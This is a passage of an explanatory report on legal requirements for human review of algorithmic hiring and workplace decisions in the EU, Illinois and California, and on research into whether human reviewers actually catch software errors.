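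All the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so teams that use other models, or a mixture, might behave differently. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged whether the agents had tested the program and tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues required it to quote evidence for each judgement, but it could still have overlooked the same things as the agents.

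## What does the law require, and does required human oversight work?

The screening firm could decide how often to review by comparing the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. In the European Union, the law also requires some human involvement, even when it costs more than it saves. The main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, both adopted in 2024. All three rely on human reviewers, who in experiments often miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

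### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because job applicants are hardly free to refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

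Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, says the article has several aims, including protecting people's ability to influence decisions and stopping decision-makers from abdicating responsibility. A firm could defeat both aims by having someone click "approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about a loan application and a score from the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court held that the decision was made when the software produced the score, because the bank relied heavily on it. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that a decision can count as automated even if a person takes part, as long as they have no qualitative impact on the outcome.

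The hiring manager who received 200 applications read only the five on the software's shortlist. She chose whom to appoint, but no person considered the other 195 applicants. On the court's reasoning, the firm probably made 195 automated decisions and needs one of the exceptions to justify them.

Courts and regulators have applied the GDPR to algorithmic management. In 2021, the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each because their systems scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency or opportunity to challenge the results. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was merely symbolic.

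A regulator can work out how long a reviewer has for each decision more easily than it can tell how carefully she thinks. A reviewer who works 150 hours a month and approves 10,000 screening decisions spends an average of at most 54 seconds on each. That may be enough time to check a licence number, but not to assess a recorded interview.

### What the AI Act adds, from December 2027

The AI Act classifies most AI used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and appraisal as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, an employer must comply with the GDPR but not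 yet with the Act's rules on human oversight.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the vendor, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that making reviewers aware of this tendency does too little about its causes in the system's design and the reviewers' working conditions.

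Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation that uses the system. The table applies the main ones to the firm that screens 10,000 applicants a month.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for the screening firm |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | If the vendor approved the software only for sales jobs, the firm shouldn't use it to screen nurses |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The reviewer must be able to overturn a rejection |
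| Make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as the firm controls them | The firm should deal with poor audio in the interviews it records |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and authorities if it presents a risk | Someone has to look at error rates as well as individual cases |
| Keep the logs under the firm's control for at least six months | A rejected applicant's case can be reconstructed later |
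| Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Staff must learn about an appraisal tool before it scores them |
| Tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Applicants must know that AI screens them |

*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarises employers' duties under the AI Act as informing workers and ensuring human oversight. Most of the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, fall on the AI system's provider. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously harms them.

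A system that only does preparatory work may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people, so software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would normally still count as high-risk. The Act doesn't cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. It might therefore not cover the call-centre program that subtracts ten points for every minute above a target, even though someone can lose her job because of its score.

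### Stronger rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive will give people who find work through apps more detailed rights. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation of significant decisions, and to written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must give her a substantiated answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

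The directive also requires platforms to provide enough reviewers with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and forbids platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing this work. This partly fixes the incentives of a reviewer who would be blamed more for a mistaken override than for a mistaken approval. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

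EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. Because a directive binds governments, a courier in any other EU country generally can't enforce these rights against a platform until that country passes its own law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

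### The Quality Jobs Act

The call-centre worker who got a warning for two long calls with bereaved customers is an ordinary employee, so the directive doesn't help her. The European Commission has promised a Quality Jobs Act that could cover people like her. It had not published the proposal by 7 December 2026, when Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that it was expected on 15 December and that trade unions already wanted the Commission to rework it.

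The proposal's requirements are therefore unknown. In July, the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed two aims for algorithmic management: making automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred", and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The European Parliament had asked in December 2025 for a directive on the subject, with rules on transparency, human oversight and consultation. In a July statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained that the Commission often identified non-legislative actions as options. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, has warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

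Even a strong proposal would take years to help employees. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, a proposal made at the end of 2026 would give employees their new rights at the end of 2031.

### Two American states

Illinois regulates results more than procedures. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and they must tell people when they use it for these purposes. The law doesn't require a human reviewer, so a firm can't defend a discriminatory tool by showing that a person approved its decisions.

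California's privacy regulations on automated decisions define what a reviewer has to do more clearly than the GDPR's word "solely" does. The regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in employment. Human involvement exempts the software only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. But firms still have a reason to appoint reviewers who meet this definition only on paper.

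Britain is considering its own rules on workplace monitoring technology. According to the law firm Littler, a government consultation sets out three broad options for intervention, based on eight principles that include human oversight.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all of them assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence doesn't support.

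If people can't provide the oversight the law requires, Green argued, the requirement does harm. It creates a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. It also lets the vendor and the agency's leaders blame the official overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong, even if nobody in her position could have prevented it.

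Simple arithmetic shows how hard the reviewer's task is. Suppose that software makes the right choice between interviewing and rejecting an applicant in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer overturns a share *d* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones. Since there are only two options, overturning a wrong decision makes it right. She improves the results only if

(1 − a) × d > a × f,

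which means that d / f must be greater than a / (1 − a).

To improve on software that is right 90% of the time, a human reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The required ratio rises with the software's accuracy. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on her own, her errors are unrelated to the software's, and she imposes her own view whenever they disagree. She then overturns 80% of its wrong decisions and 20% of its right ones, a ratio of only four, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If she instead intervenes only when she has clear evidence, and overturns 30% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones, accuracy rises to about 92%.

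Experiments suggest that few people are this selective. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. But doing at least as well as the better of the two is a high standard for a law that protects individuals. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still prevent a few outrageous dismissals, and the average gives those no more weight than any other error.

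Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it through a democratic process. Agencies could still use human reviewers, but the burden of proof would be on whoever claims that the reviewers will catch the algorithm's errors.

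The first half of this proposal transfers easily to a private employer. The screening firm could plant errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate, and if they caught only 5% of the errors, it could not honestly present them as a safeguard. The second half is harder to transfer because a firm has no electorate. A works council or union could take that role, but neither normally represents rejected job applicants.

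Green's point about blame also needs some adjustment, because the GDPR and the AI Act place legal responsibility on the organisation, not on the reviewer it employs. But the organisation can still discipline the reviewer for missing an error she had 54 seconds to find. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who exercise their powers, though it is less clear whether it would protect one who missed an error.

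### The reply: give reviewers what they need

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful decisions and should not be a way to deflect accountability. But it treats this as a problem of poor implementation. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions and isn't a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm.

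The EDPS describes several mistaken assumptions that lead to useless oversight. One is that software will refer unusual cases to a person. A benefits system, for example, may process an application with conflicting income records like any other unless its designers program it to alert someone. Another is that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decisions are in effect automated.

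A third mistaken assumption is that reviewers have real authority. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, regardless of its members' expertise.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the EDPS uses for its definition of oversight, proposed four conditions for an effective overseer. The overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer fails the third condition, and one whose bonus depends on speed may fail the fourth. The AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't explicitly mention time or incentives.

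The best evidence for this reply comes from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a fault had caused the office's software to show some wrong risk scores. The call workers, who decided which reports of possible neglect to investigate, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the calls and could look up the families' records, so they had other information to check the score against.

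The staff were making real decisions with serious consequences, and they didn't know that anyone would later study those decisions. The case doesn't show that every reviewer with good information will do as well, because these workers had made such decisions before the software arrived. A recruiter who has only seen the software's shortlists may never acquire that experience. The errors also came from faulty data, and someone with the right data can notice such errors. The case gives less reason to expect that reviewers will catch a subtle bias they share.

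Green and the EDPS disagree less than they seem to, since both reject human review that exists in name only. Their remaining dispute is over who must prove that oversight works, and when. Under the AI Act, an employer can appoint trained people with authority and start using a system without showing that they catch any errors. Green would make the employer test them first. His approach seems better for decisions such as dismissal, where testing is a small burden compared with the harm a wrong decision can do, but it would be wasted effort for software that allocates meeting rooms.

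### Does a human reviewer make people trust the system too much?

Oversight can also fail by making people trust a decision more because they believe someone checked it, even if the check didn't improve it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same software to plan treatments. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Most patients would probably prefer the second, but their preference is justified only if the doctors improve the plans.

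According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. People expect a human to consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to objections and accept responsibility. Each of these expectations can be wrong. For example, a doctor may understand the software no better than the patient does, and a reviewer may have no authority to change anything.

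Naming a human alongside an AI doesn't remove all the distrust that AI attracts. In a study that In-Mind cites, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed more than 2,000 people identical medical advice with different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable when the label named both a physician and an AI than when it named only a physician. Most of this research asks people to judge imaginary cases, and they may react differently when they have just lost a job.

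The evidence that a human presence reassures people and the evidence that reviewers miss errors mostly come from separate studies. Researchers would need to measure both the reassurance and the missed errors in the same system to show that announced oversight creates unwarranted trust at work. For instance, they could tell a random half of rejected applicants that a person reviews the software's decisions, then compare how many in each half ask for reconsideration.

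Such trust could do harm by reducing complaints. Suppose that software wrongly rejects 300 applicants a month. If the firm says that software made the decision, 10% of them complain, and all 30 get the error corrected. The firm then adds a hurried reviewer, who catches 5% of the errors, or 15. Only 5% of the remaining 285 applicants now complain, because they think a person has already considered their case, and about 14 more errors are corrected. The total is 29, one fewer than before the firm paid for a reviewer. These figures are invented, but a firm could collect the real ones, and publishing its reviewers' catch rate would be more honest than announcing only that a human is involved.

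### Individual rights or collective bargaining?

The call-centre worker could ask for a human review of her warning. If the reviewer listens to the two calls and cancels the warning, she has a remedy within days and doesn't need a union. But the software will treat the next worker with a bereaved customer the same way. A union could instead negotiate for the firm to use the median call length, which would prevent most of these warnings.

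Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review, but they argue that individual and privacy rights are not enough. A system can comply with data protection law while setting unreasonable targets. They want unions to bargain over whether and how a firm introduces software, since workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence. The OECD experiment they cite tested consultation, so it provides little evidence about bargaining.

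The labour lawyers Atkinson and Collins also favour collective bargaining and a legal duty to assess a new system's effects on human rights before introducing it. Both safeguards apply in advance and can be adapted to a particular workplace. Their proposal is close to Green's demand for justification before use, but gives workers' representatives the role that Green gives the voting public.

Information is another reason to act collectively. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) proposes full information rights for both workers and their representatives. It warns that a company could overwhelm individuals with technical data, whereas representatives can build expertise. IFOW also argues that requiring a human "in the loop" at every point may be counterproductive. It says people should instead discuss a system before the firm introduces it, assess its effects while it runs, and be available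 to reconsider decisions afterwards.

Individual workers can use their data rights without waiting for a collective agreement, as Uber drivers have done by using the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend themselves. Unions that investigate algorithms also depend on data that individual members request. A pending proposal to amend the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU, according to a study for the European Trade Union Institute described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The institute belongs to the trade union movement, so it is not a neutral observer.

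Collective bargaining doesn't protect everyone. Many workplaces have no union or works council, and some councils lack the expertise to analyse software. Representatives may also accept a system that suits most of their members but harms a few, such as people whose accents the software transcribes badly. Those few need a right that the majority can't bargain away. EU law partly provides this, since the Court of Justice held in 2024 that workplace agreements on employees' data must comply with the GDPR.

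Rejected applicants are in the weakest position under either approach. They have no representatives in the firm, and each sees only one decision, usually without reasons. An applicant who suspects the software misheard her can ask for a review, but she can't discover that it mishears 8% of people like her unless the firm, a regulator or a court compares the cases.
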